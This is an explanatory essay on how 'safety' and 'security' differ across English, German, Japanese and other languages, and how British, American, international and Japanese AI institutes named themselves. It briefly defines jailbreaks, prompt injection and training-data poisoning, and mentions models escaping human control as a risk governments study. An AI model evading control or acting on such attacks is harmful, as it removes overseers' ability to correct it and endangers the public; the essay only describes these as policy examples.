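# Safety and security across languages, and the names of national AI institutes

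## What "safety" and "security" mean, and which languages separate them

In English, safety and security both mean protection from harm. Engineers use the words more narrowly, with safety covering unintended harm, such as faults, errors and accidents, and security covering deliberate harm, such as attack, theft and misuse. German and Spanish each have one word for both, Sicherheit and seguridad. French has two words, but they do not match the English pair.

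The difference became more important politically after November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced institutes to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Both countries put "safety" in the institute's name, and some others followed. In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network of such bodies changed their English names, and the British one replaced "safety" with "security". But an institute in Germany, Japan or South Korea also has a name in the local language, which may have no exact match for either English word. Whether the English changes could carry over into those names depends on what the English words mean, and English speakers agree on that less than one might expect.

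*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes an AI safety institute, based on the British, American and Japanese examples, as a government body with technical staff and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI systems. It has no regulatory powers. Its main work is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also does research, helps to develop standards, and cooperates with other governments and with companies. A body can fit this description under another name. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with a body of roughly this kind in 2024, including Singapore with its Digital Trust Centre, France with an AI evaluation centre, and the European Union with its AI Office, which, unlike the others, does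 regulate.

### Two tests for the English words

Safety and security are usually distinguished by intent. In *Security* (2023), a page by Havtil, Norway's regulator for offshore petroleum, safety means preventing mishaps and accidents, and security means preventing deliberate acts. Jore (2019) observes in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety* that academic writers often make the same distinction. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply it to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They consider an AI system safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes, and secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A chatbot has a safety problem if gaps in its training data lead it to give wrong medical advice to a user who relies on it. It has a security problem if an attacker gets malicious code out of it through prompt injection, which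 is text written to override the chatbot's instructions.

Lin and colleagues use an example from computer networks to show why the distinction between safety and security matters to engineers. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy channel and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that noise has damaged the message. This works well against noise, but it doesn't protect against an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because the eavesdropper can compute a new checksum for the altered version. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

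The intent test doesn't settle every case. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and give Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which failed publicly in 2016, as an example. These users act on purpose, so this is hardly an accident, but calling them attackers seems too strong. Qi and colleagues leave them in a grey area.

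The other test is the direction of the harm. In *Safety Versus Security*, a conference paper on computer security in nuclear plants, Clements and StJohn-Green quote a formula they credit to the software engineer Barry Boehm: for safety, "the system must not harm the world", and for security, the world must not harm the system. By this test, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety failure. Poisoning a model's training data with false examples so that the model learns to misbehave is a security failure, because the attacker has harmed the system.

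The direction test does not work for a chain of harms. Suppose that somebody hacks the self-driving car and makes it crash. The attack harms the car's software, and the car then harms people on the road. Qi and colleagues call the hack a security failure and the crash a safety failure, which is reasonable but does not help anyone who has to classify the whole event under one word. They find a similar problem in the debate over jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its own restrictions. Critics say that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are too naive to be dangerous, so there is little need to worry. A security researcher can answer that the restriction is part of the system, so breaking it is a failure whatever the quality of the instructions.

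The two tests also disagree with each other. Applied strictly, they sort four simple cases like this:

| Case | By intent | By direction of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A self-driving car misjudges a crossing and hits a pedestrian | safety | safety |
| An attacker poisons a model's training data | security | security |
| A flood ruins the servers that run a model | safety | security |
| A user gets a chatbot's help with a biological weapon | security | safety |

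The biological weapon is the case that matters for the institutes, since their evaluators largely test for this kind of misuse. A government can put that work under either "safety" or "security". The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, issued at the summit where Britain launched its institute, counted both intentional misuse and unintended loss of control of frontier AI as safety risks. As Lin and colleagues note, the International AI Safety Report of 2025 also uses "safety" in this broad sense and keeps "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. That is close to the direction test. When the British institute adopted the word "security" in 2025, it distinguished the two by intent instead. A change of name from one word to the other therefore need not change the work much, at least on misuse, but a narrow "security" does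 exclude work on accidents and malfunctions.

### How loosely English keeps its own distinction

Engineers noticed the ambiguity long before there were AI institutes. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of both words and found that the meanings vary considerably from one context to another. Their framework, SEMA, is a grid that compares definitions by whether a risk comes from accident or malice and whether its consequences fall on the system or its surroundings, the same two questions as in the table above. They wanted people from different trades to see that they meant different things, early enough in a design to avoid gaps in coverage, rather than to pick a correct definition. They mapped definitions from the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks onto SEMA, and found inconsistencies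 and overlaps. Clements and StJohn-Green quote the same work as finding "dozens" of definitions, some only slightly different from each other and some completely incompatible.

*The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2016) studied everyday English usage instead of definitions. It coded and compared the words and grammatical constructions that appear around the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and the adjectives "risky", "safe" and "secure". The nouns have so many widely used senses that a single unified definition of any of them would be extremely difficult. The evidence only partially supported the distinctions that specialists make. People also often use the adjectives in the comparative, which counts against treating safety or security as something a system simply has or lacks.

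The intent test does not always hold in everyday speech. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Feeling sure about 'safety' and 'security'*, a safe road has no skids or potholes and a secure road has no armed insurgents, which fits the specialists' distinction. But "safe streets" are streets free of crime, and crime is intentional. "Security" is also used more broadly. The European Union's 2009 electricity directive, as reproduced in *Security*, an entry in the online critical infrastructure glossary CIPedia, defines "security" to cover both the supply of electricity and "technical safety".

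In English, either word can cover both meanings, and AI researchers use both words this way. Qi and colleagues cite one group that places many security problems inside AI safety and a writer from the security community who treats AI safety as a part of AI security. They also describe how this could go wrong. If academics call for "AI safety" rules and assume the term includes attacks, officials used to the narrow sense could write rules about accidents and unintentionally leave out protection from attackers.

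Spanish and Chinese engineers have to deal with the difference between accidents and attacks as much as English-speaking ones do, whether or not their languages have separate words for safety and security. Qi and colleagues point out that accidental failures are fairly stable over time, so an engineer with enough data can estimate how often they happen. Attacks are not predictable in this way. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million runs may occur every time if someone who knows about it controls the conditions. Clements and StJohn-Green give the example of all the redundant pumps in a nuclear plant failing at the same moment, which engineers can treat as very improbable unless an adversary arranges it.

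### Is English unusual?

In the week of the British renaming, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which called English "one of the few languages" that separates the two ideas. It explained "safety" as preventing harm in general and "security" as often implying an adversary. Its example of a language without the distinction was Chinese, which uses ānquán for both, including in discussions of AI.

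This claim is common. Sarah Spiekermann, writing about the design of digital environments, goes a little further and says that most languages do not differentiate between the two, giving German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish as examples. Clements and StJohn-Green list Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Danish. These lists are short, and apart from Chinese they contain only European languages. Justifying "few" or "most" would take something like a count of languages, which neither list provides.

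Arabic has separate words for safety (salāma) and security (amn), and an Arab 48 report on Germany's AI institute, which the government announced in June 2026, uses them distinctly throughout. It describes the institute as one for salāma, and uses amn for cybersecurity, Germany's information security office and the National Security Council. It keeps the distinction even when explaining that the salāma institute will examine what AI models mean for amn in computer networks.

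Lithuanian has a similar pair, sauga for safety and saugumas for security. In its report on the same decision, Kauno diena, a newspaper in Kaunas, used forms of saugumas for the National Security Council and for cybersecurity, while the article's web address has saugos, the genitive of sauga, for the institute. One word in a web address is weaker evidence than the Arabic text. Neither report is enough to tell how strictly speakers of the language keep the distinction in other settings, and English speakers don't keep it strictly either. But Arabic, one of the world's largest languages, does have the distinction. The Center was right about Chinese, but the evidence so far suggests it was wrong to say "few".

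Languages that lack the English pair do not all lack it in the same way. They follow three patterns:

| Pattern | Language | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One word for both | German | Sicherheit |
| | Spanish | seguridad |
| | Portuguese | segurança |
| | Russian | bezopasnost' |
| | Danish | sikkerhed |
| | Chinese | ānquán |
| Two words that match the English pair badly | French | sûreté and sécurité, whose roles change from one industry to another |
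| | Swedish | säkerhet and trygghet, a lasting sense of stability |
| Several words divided by field | Japanese | anzen for safety, sekyuriti mostly for computers, anzen hoshō for national security |
| | Korean | anjeon for safety, boan for guarding information and premises, anbo for national security |

Swedish has the word trygghet as well as säkerhet, and a dictionary may well translate trygghet as "safety" or "security". Listing Swedish as a one-word language because of säkerhet, as Spiekermann does and as Clements and StJohn-Green do, can therefore mislead. According to The Local's *Swedish word of the day* (2021), säkerhet is protection from outside threats such as burglary, and trygghet is a longer-term feeling of being on firm ground, as in financial trygghet. This distinction is of little use to an engineer who wants to tell an accident from an attack.

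Where a language has one word for both safety and security, that word does not mean exactly the same thing as its counterpart in another such language. Goddard, Junker and Ye (2024), in *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán*, paraphrased the English, German and Chinese words in very simple vocabulary that translates readily between languages, and checked their analysis against collections of real text. They found larger differences than many people would expect, and tie them to culture. Translating Sicherheit as ānquán is therefore already an approximation.

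### Having one word and still making the difference

Speakers of a language that has one word for safety and security can still tell the two apart. Clements and StJohn-Green describe a presentation on nuclear security for new leaders of nuclear facilities, who had backgrounds in nuclear engineering and safety. The slides were written in English and translated into Spanish. At the rehearsal, someone noticed that the audience would take "seguridad" to mean the accident prevention they already knew. Spanish could express the intended meaning with additional adjectives or qualifiers, but the translator had left them out.

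Where one word covers both safety and security, speakers can show which they mean in several ways. Sometimes the context is enough. EU-OSHA's *Safety systems*, an entry in the thesaurus of the European Union's agency for safety at work, gives Sicherheitssystem in German, sistemas de seguridad in Spanish and systèmes de sécurité in French, and readers of a list of terms about workplace accidents will not take these to mean burglar alarms. Writers also form compounds. French researchers on industrial control systems write sécurité-innocuité when they mean that a system does no harm, and sécurité-immunité when they mean that it resists attack. A third way is to borrow a word. ConceptNet's *security*, an entry in a multilingual word database, lists the loanword sekyuriti beside anzen for Japanese, and sekuriti beside several other words, including keamanan and keselamatan, for Indonesian.

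These devices need extra words and some attention, and they fail when either is missing. An English-speaking contributor to the Sicherheitspolitik-Blog, a German blog on security policy, wondered for a long time what protection the rather unathletic staff with "DB-Sicherheit" on their uniforms could offer on the German railways. Then he saw a first-aid kit on one man's belt and realised that "Sicherheit" could also mean safety. Clements and StJohn-Green worry about more serious confusions, such as a manager who turns down a request for protection against attackers because "Seguridad is already funded". Official names carry the same risk because they are short, and a qualifier that any engineer would insist on in a technical document is likely to be dropped first.

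### Language or ministry

There are two obvious explanations for what a country's AI institute calls itself, and they lead to different expectations.

One explanation is that the language determined the name. If German has only Sicherheit, a German institute will have Sicherheit in its native name even if nobody in the government thought about accidents and attackers. The English name is then a translation, and "safety" or "security" in it may reflect little more than which word was fashionable in English that year. On this view, the renamings of 2025 should have left native names unchanged in countries with one word for both, because there was no other word to switch to. The seguridad story partly supports this explanation, because the people involved lost a distinction they all cared about when they changed languages.

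The other explanation is that the name depends on the host ministry or agency. Ministries have their own fields and budgets, and they name new bodies after what they already do. A ministry for science or industry would tend to emphasise reliable products, while an interior ministry or a cybersecurity agency would emphasise defence against attackers. There is evidence for this in the United States, where two agencies of one government share the same vocabulary but fund different work. Qi and colleagues describe a U.S. National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excludes research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, has its own programme on AI that resists deliberate deception. The British renaming also supports this explanation, because English had both words before and after 2025, so something other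 than vocabulary must account for the change.

The two explanations are hard to separate in a country with one word, because the native name would be the same under either. The evidence there has to come from the English name, the institute's tasks and whoever chose them. Countries with several words are more informative. A South Korean official naming an institute has to pick among anjeon, boan and anbo, and a choice that matches the host ministry's field favours the ministry explanation. An institute inside a cybersecurity agency that still uses the word for safety from accidents would count against it.

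## The English names that changed in 2025 and those that did not

Four bodies dropped "safety" from their English names between February 2025 and May 2026. One of them, the American institute, changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

| Body | Old name | New name | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
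| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| American institute | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 3 June 2025 |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |
| American consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | 29 May 2026 |
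| American institute, again | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | by 12 October 2026 |

Only the British institute took "security" instead. The Americans and the network chose names that contain neither word.

### Britain: "security" for "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. According to that day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which was to work with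 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

The UK government had used "security" differently when it set up the institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defines AI security as the protection of AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Both were in the institute's scope. The definitions roughly separate harm done by AI from harm done to it, so help with a weapon is a safety problem and the theft of a model is a security problem.

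When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it also changed what it meant by "security". In 2023, "AI security" had covered only attacks on AI systems themselves, a meaning close to information security. None of the examples the government gave in 2025 to explain "security" were attacks of that kind, and all of them would have counted as safety in 2023. The word now meant mostly harm that people do on purpose with the help of AI.

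The government was explicit about what the institute would leave out: it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been in the original plan. In 2023 the government named four areas for early evaluations:

- "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those that could help criminals and other attackers;
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects;
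- the safety and security of AI systems, including how easily users can get around their safeguards;
- loss of control, where people can no longer constrain what a system does.

It also suggested research on tools that would search training data for bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects against discrimination by AI systems.

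Kyle nevertheless insisted that the work "won't change". Ten days after the speech, he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In an ITN interview reported by Brooksl, he said he had changed the name to be honest with the public about the institute's actual work. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also said that it had focused on security from the start.

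There is some support for this. Three months before the renaming, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, listed what its tests covered: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards, and impacts on society. By then the institute had evaluated 16 models. Four of these five subjects fit well with what Kyle announced in Munich. Bias would have come under impacts on society, but Ilott and Leung did not mention it, and the founding document had only said what early evaluations would "likely" cover. The government therefore seems to have dropped a plan to work on bias, and perhaps not much actual work. "Always" is still too strong, because the institute began with bias among its declared priorities and a new team for criminal misuse is itself a change.

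Loss of control is the strongest evidence against reading "security" in the narrow sense. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. In the letter to Onwurah he added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Most engineers would call it a safety failure if a model escaped human control without anyone wanting it to, and the founding document called such events accidents. Intent therefore explains most, but not all, of what the British government put under "security". The list makes more sense if "security" means protection from harm serious enough to threaten the state or the public. Such harm includes some accidents and excludes most everyday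 errors, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice.

Other parts of the institute's vocabulary stayed the same. The abbreviation is still AISI, since "safety" and "security" begin with the same letter. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page still gave its goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and its subject as risks to "national security and public safety". The page also listed work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and featured a study of how chatbots persuade people. In 2023 the government had put persuasion under both misuse and effects on society. The wording of the mission statement did change. In 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote of giving governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI systems", but the 2026 page has a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

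The explanation that names follow ministries, at least in its simple form, does not fit the British case well, because the institute belonged to the same science and technology department before and after February 2025. But its new or closer partners were the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, where "security" is the usual word.

### The American institute: "security" in the remit only

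Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed in the name of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The new abbreviation, CAISI, keeps the letters AISI, but the S now stands for standards and the last I for innovation.

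The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name, but "security" comes up in most of the centre's tasks, in two senses. One task is to develop guidelines for improving the security of AI systems, which the British had called AI security in 2023. Another is to evaluate AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also examine AI systems from adversary countries for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

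The American centre and the British institute therefore do similar work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, under different names. Their remits differ elsewhere. Lutnick's list does not include fraud, child sexual abuse or loss of human control. It does include assessing the state of international competition in AI and representing American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome, two tasks that no British minister assigned to the institute in 2025.

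Here the name does match the host, since the centre stayed inside NIST, which works on measurement and technical standards. "Standards" therefore describes the parent agency better than "Safety" did. But NIST had also housed the AI Safety Institute, so that does not explain why the name changed in June 2025 and not before.

The next change affected the "AI" in the name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order requiring federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and letters. According to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence" covers. It is not limited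 to systems that outperform people, which is the term's usual meaning in discussions of AI.

By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the centre's present name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre's tasks hardly changed. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other noticeable difference is that the centre now works with "NIST staff", where Lutnick had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

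Reporters have not followed either change very closely. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) still uses "safety" in its headline and describes the centre's job as assessing "the safety of AI", although the word had not been in the centre's name for 17 months and was not in its remit. This is good evidence that "safety" remains the ordinary English term for testing AI for dangers of all kinds, including weapons and cyberattacks, whatever governments prefer.

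### The consortium

NIST also runs a consortium, first announced in 2023, that brought together more than 280 outside organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. The consortium kept "Safety Institute" in its name for almost a year after the institute dropped those words from its own. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, connected the change with the administration's earlier move away from "safety".

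NIST said the name reflected a wider scope. The consortium would continue some of its previous work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. Its six task groups work on areas such as draft testing standards, evaluation methods, and templates for documenting data and models. NIST also restarted an earlier consortium group on chemical and biological security, so here too "security" is still used one level below the name.

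Another of the American consortium's six groups has "Bias Effects" in its title. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. The British government, by contrast, had treated bias as a subject outside security.

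### The international network: measurement in place of safety

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began on 21 November 2024 in San Francisco. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" that aimed to advance AI safety. The old name was never quite exact, because some members were offices of other kinds. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

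The network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, held alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's announcement of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, gives the reason as "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with AI. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time, but the network did not adopt the British term "security". In the announcement, that word appears only in the name of the British institute, and the minister quoted, Kanishka Narayan, talks about trust.

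By then neither "safety" nor "security" would have suited all the members. The British had dropped "safety", the Americans had dropped it without adopting "security", and several other members still used "safety". A name based on "measurement" avoids the choice. No member has given this as the reason, but a network that needs its members' agreement obviously benefits from words that nobody objects to.

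The work itself is another reason to use the word "measurement". *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the San Diego discussions, lists as an open question whether evaluators should always start from a risk model, a theory of how what they measure could lead to harm in the real world. Participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, and that some only record how well a model does on a public benchmark. Such evaluations belong under "measurement", and calling them safety or security work would stretch those terms.

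Official documents now mix the old and new names. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It dates from February 2025, ten months before the network was renamed, but the current version, last updated in June 2026, credits the exercise to the network under its new name. A few lines later it refers to the participants as "AI Safety Institutes and government mandated offices". The British have been more careful with their old name. The anniversary article by Ilott and Leung still uses "AI Safety Institute" throughout, with a note at the top giving the date of the change.

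### The English-language institutes that stayed with "safety"

Most of the national institutes did not change their names as the British and American ones did. Singapore, whose government works in English, had designated its Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute in 2024. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still refers to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and uses "Safety" for Canada's institute too. The Singapore institute contributed an article on how to test complete AI systems, meaning a model together with the tools and software around it. The other members do the same kind of technical work, and it does not require either "safety" or "security" in an institute's name.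 The Singapore institute also publishes on its website the network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

India's government announced an AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, 15 days before Kyle's speech in Munich, and has not followed Britain in replacing "safety" with "security". India was not among the network's ten members, although the network planned to meet at the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026.

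Australia is the more informative case, because its government chose the word "safety" after the British and American governments had dropped it. Australia had belonged to the network since 2024 without an institute of its own. For the exercise on languages, it drew on researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, among others. In November 2025 the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, which was to start work early in 2026. The difference in names did not prevent an agreement between Australia and Britain in May 2026.

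In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, called the whole group of national bodies "AI Security Institutes", extending the British name to institutes that had not adopted it, including those of Singapore, India, Australia and Canada. The abbreviation "AISIs" would have avoided this, because the S can stand for either word. It stood for "safety" when Ilott and Leung wrote about a network of "AISIs" in 2024, and a British minister can use it today to mean "security" without any other country having to rename its institute.

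## Japan: an institute named with an English loanword

Japan calls its institute AI Sēfuti Insutityūto, the English phrase "AI Safety Institute" written in katakana, the script that Japanese writers use mainly for loanwords. Japanese has native words for safety and for national security, so the government did not have to borrow the English. When Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in 2025, Japan kept sēfuti, though it could have switched to sekyuriti, another common loanword, without changing the abbreviation AISI.

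### The Japanese words

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave her ministers a list of instructions on AI that used most of this vocabulary. The instructions appear in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, Cabinet Office slides from early 2026 on the government's response to proposals from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. Takaichi began by linking AI to anzen hoshō (national security). She then mentioned growing unease about the anzensei (safety) of AI, called for a drastic strengthening of the AI Sēfuti Insutityūto (AI Safety Institute), and told two ministers to do everything they could for AI sekyuriti (security).

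Anzen is the everyday word for safety. In engineering it can have the narrow English sense, as in kinō anzen (functional safety), which concerns protective functions that must still work when a machine fails. Japan AISI's annual report of 31 March 2026, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), uses the term in a passage on international standards. But anzen can also cover deliberate harm. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed new duties for companies whose AI people could misuse for cyberattacks, or for terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), an article on the small news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, these companies would have to take measures for anzen kakuho, "ensuring safety", and report to the government.

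The suffix -sei turns anzen into anzensei, the property of being safe. Officials apply this word to robots that work beside people, as in the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan of 7 April for strengthening the institute. AI anzensei is also the government's usual term for AI safety. The Cabinet Office calls the 2023 Bletchley summit the AI Anzensei Samitto, but Japan AISI calls it the AI Sēfuti Samitto in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024), an introduction to its work.

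National security has its own term in Japanese, anzen hoshō, literally "guarantee of safety". The National Security Secretariat, one of the government bodies that cooperate on the institute, is called the Kokka Anzen Hoshō Kyoku (kokka means "state"). The Cabinet Office's April draft also treats national security and cybersecurity as separate lines of work. The Cabinet Office would consult the government's cybersecurity office and the Digital Agency on cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity office, the Defence Ministry and the police on anzen hoshō. Japanese therefore does separate national security from safety, and is more precise in this respect than English, where "security" alone can mean national security or computer security.

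Officials do not always keep to the separation. In the April draft, one of the institute's three missions is to deter events that threaten kokka no anzen, "the safety of the state", such as harm to people's lives and property. The same draft proposes, in a heading, to combine the best of the world's three types of "AI anzen hoshō strategy". The three types are testing of models by the government itself, as in Britain and the United States; law and market rules, as in the European Union; and practical guidance from a research community, as in Singapore, Canada and South Korea. Little of this is national security in the usual sense, and anzensei would fit the heading at least as well.

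Sekyuriti usually means the protection of computers and data, as in saibā sekyuriti (cybersecurity), but it has other uses. For example, the April draft mentions sekyuriti kuriaransu, the security clearance system that controls who may see sensitive government information.

Anshin, the last of these words, means peace of mind, somewhat like Swedish trygghet. Officials often pair it with anzen, which describes the condition of things rather than how people feel about them. The government's 2024 innovation strategy has a heading on ensuring the anzen and anshin of AI. In slides from January 2025, Japan AISI (2025) listed the subjects under that heading: voluntary governance and possible new rules, AI anzensei (safety), false information, and intellectual property. AI safety is only one of these subjects, and few English readers would look for intellectual property under "safety and security".

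The pair causes a small problem in translation. In 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced international guidelines for developers of advanced AI. The Japanese documents describe the aim as AI that is anzen, anshin and trustworthy, while the English ones use "safe, secure and trustworthy". An English-speaking engineer will probably take "secure" to mean resistant to attack, but the corresponding Japanese word, anshin, means peace of mind, and the Japanese phrase does not include sekyuriti, the loanword for security.

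### How the institute got its name

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute in December 2023, a month after Britain launched its own at Bletchley. It opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) that also works on information security. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the English press release from that day, calls it the "AI Safety Institute". The Cabinet Office now gives the official English name as Japan AI Safety Institute, or J-AISI.

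The institute does not regulate. Its secretary-general, Kenji Hiramoto, stressed this in a talk at a seminar on AI rules (Hiramoto 2024, *AIと規制について*) and described the institute as a body that supports the government and connects researchers and companies. He also said that it would set its scope flexibly, taking account of trends in Japan and abroad. Ten ministries and other central government bodies, including the Defence Ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat, took part from the start, as did five research and technology agencies.

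*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a set of Cabinet Office slides from the month the institute was founded, lists a broad first set of tasks. The institute was to study standards and checking tools for anzensei, technology against disinformation, and the relation between AI and cybersecurity. It was also to work out how to carry out evaluations and to cooperate with the AI Safety Institutes of Britain and the United States. Cybersecurity was therefore part of its work a year before Britain renamed its institute.

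The institute's two annual reports and the Cabinet Office's later accounts of the founding do not explain the loanword. The closest thing to a reason is a remark in the founding slides that Japan was setting up an AI Sēfuti Insutityūto "as in the United States and Britain", which suggests that the government copied the name together with the idea. A shared name was probably useful, since one of the institute's first tasks was to cooperate with its British and American counterparts, but no official has given this as a reason.

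Journalists described the institute with native words. *AI Safety Institute*, a page of links on a personal blog, lists two early headlines. On 16 December 2023 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, wrote of a new organisation to ensure the anzensei of AI. The day after the founding, Security NEXT, a news site on information security, wrote of a body to examine methods of evaluating AI's anzensei. Neither headline uses sēfuti. They were not attempts to translate the name, but they show that a native name would have been easy to find.

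The institute's staff also mix the languages. In October 2024 its director, Akiko Murakami, gave a talk at a technology fair. The talk's title, *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介* (Murakami, 2024), uses AI anzensei for the field and the English name, in Latin letters, for the institute. In conversation people often use neither word for safety, because they pronounce the abbreviation AISI as a single word, eishī.

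Neither the language nor the host agency explains the name particularly well. Japanese has the words anzensei, sēfuti and sekyuriti, and sekyuriti would have been a natural candidate if the name had followed the host agency's field. An IPA page from 15 February 2024, the day after the founding, puts sekyuriti first in its title, "Security, safety for AI". The host may still partly explain the name, because METI, the ministry above IPA, is responsible for industry, which fits "safety" better. But the simplest account is that Japan imitated the British and the Americans, as the name is English written in Japanese script.

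### What the institute includes in "AI sēfuti"

The institute defines AI sēfuti at the start of both annual reports. The definition is a single long sentence that begins with a "human-centred" way of thinking and ends by describing a state in which five things hold. A purpose is attached to each of them:

| What must hold | Japanese term | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | anzensei | to reduce the social risks of using AI |
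| Fairness | kōheisei | the same |
| Protection of privacy | puraibashī hogo | to prevent, for example, improper use of personal information |
| Security | sekyuriti kakuho | to deal with risks such as weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside |
| Transparency | tōmeisei | to keep systems verifiable and give people suitable information |

A note adds that social risks include physical, psychological and economic ones.

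The first clause is the broadest. It joins safety to fairness and gives them one purpose, so discrimination by a hiring system counts as a failure of AI sēfuti just as an injury by a robot does. The note widens the clause further by adding economic loss and psychological harm, which engineers would not usually count as safety issues. The clause does not mention intent. If a user gets a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, the case fits most naturally here, among the social risks, because nobody has attacked the AI system itself.

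The privacy clause also leaves intent open. A company can use personal data improperly through carelessness or on purpose.

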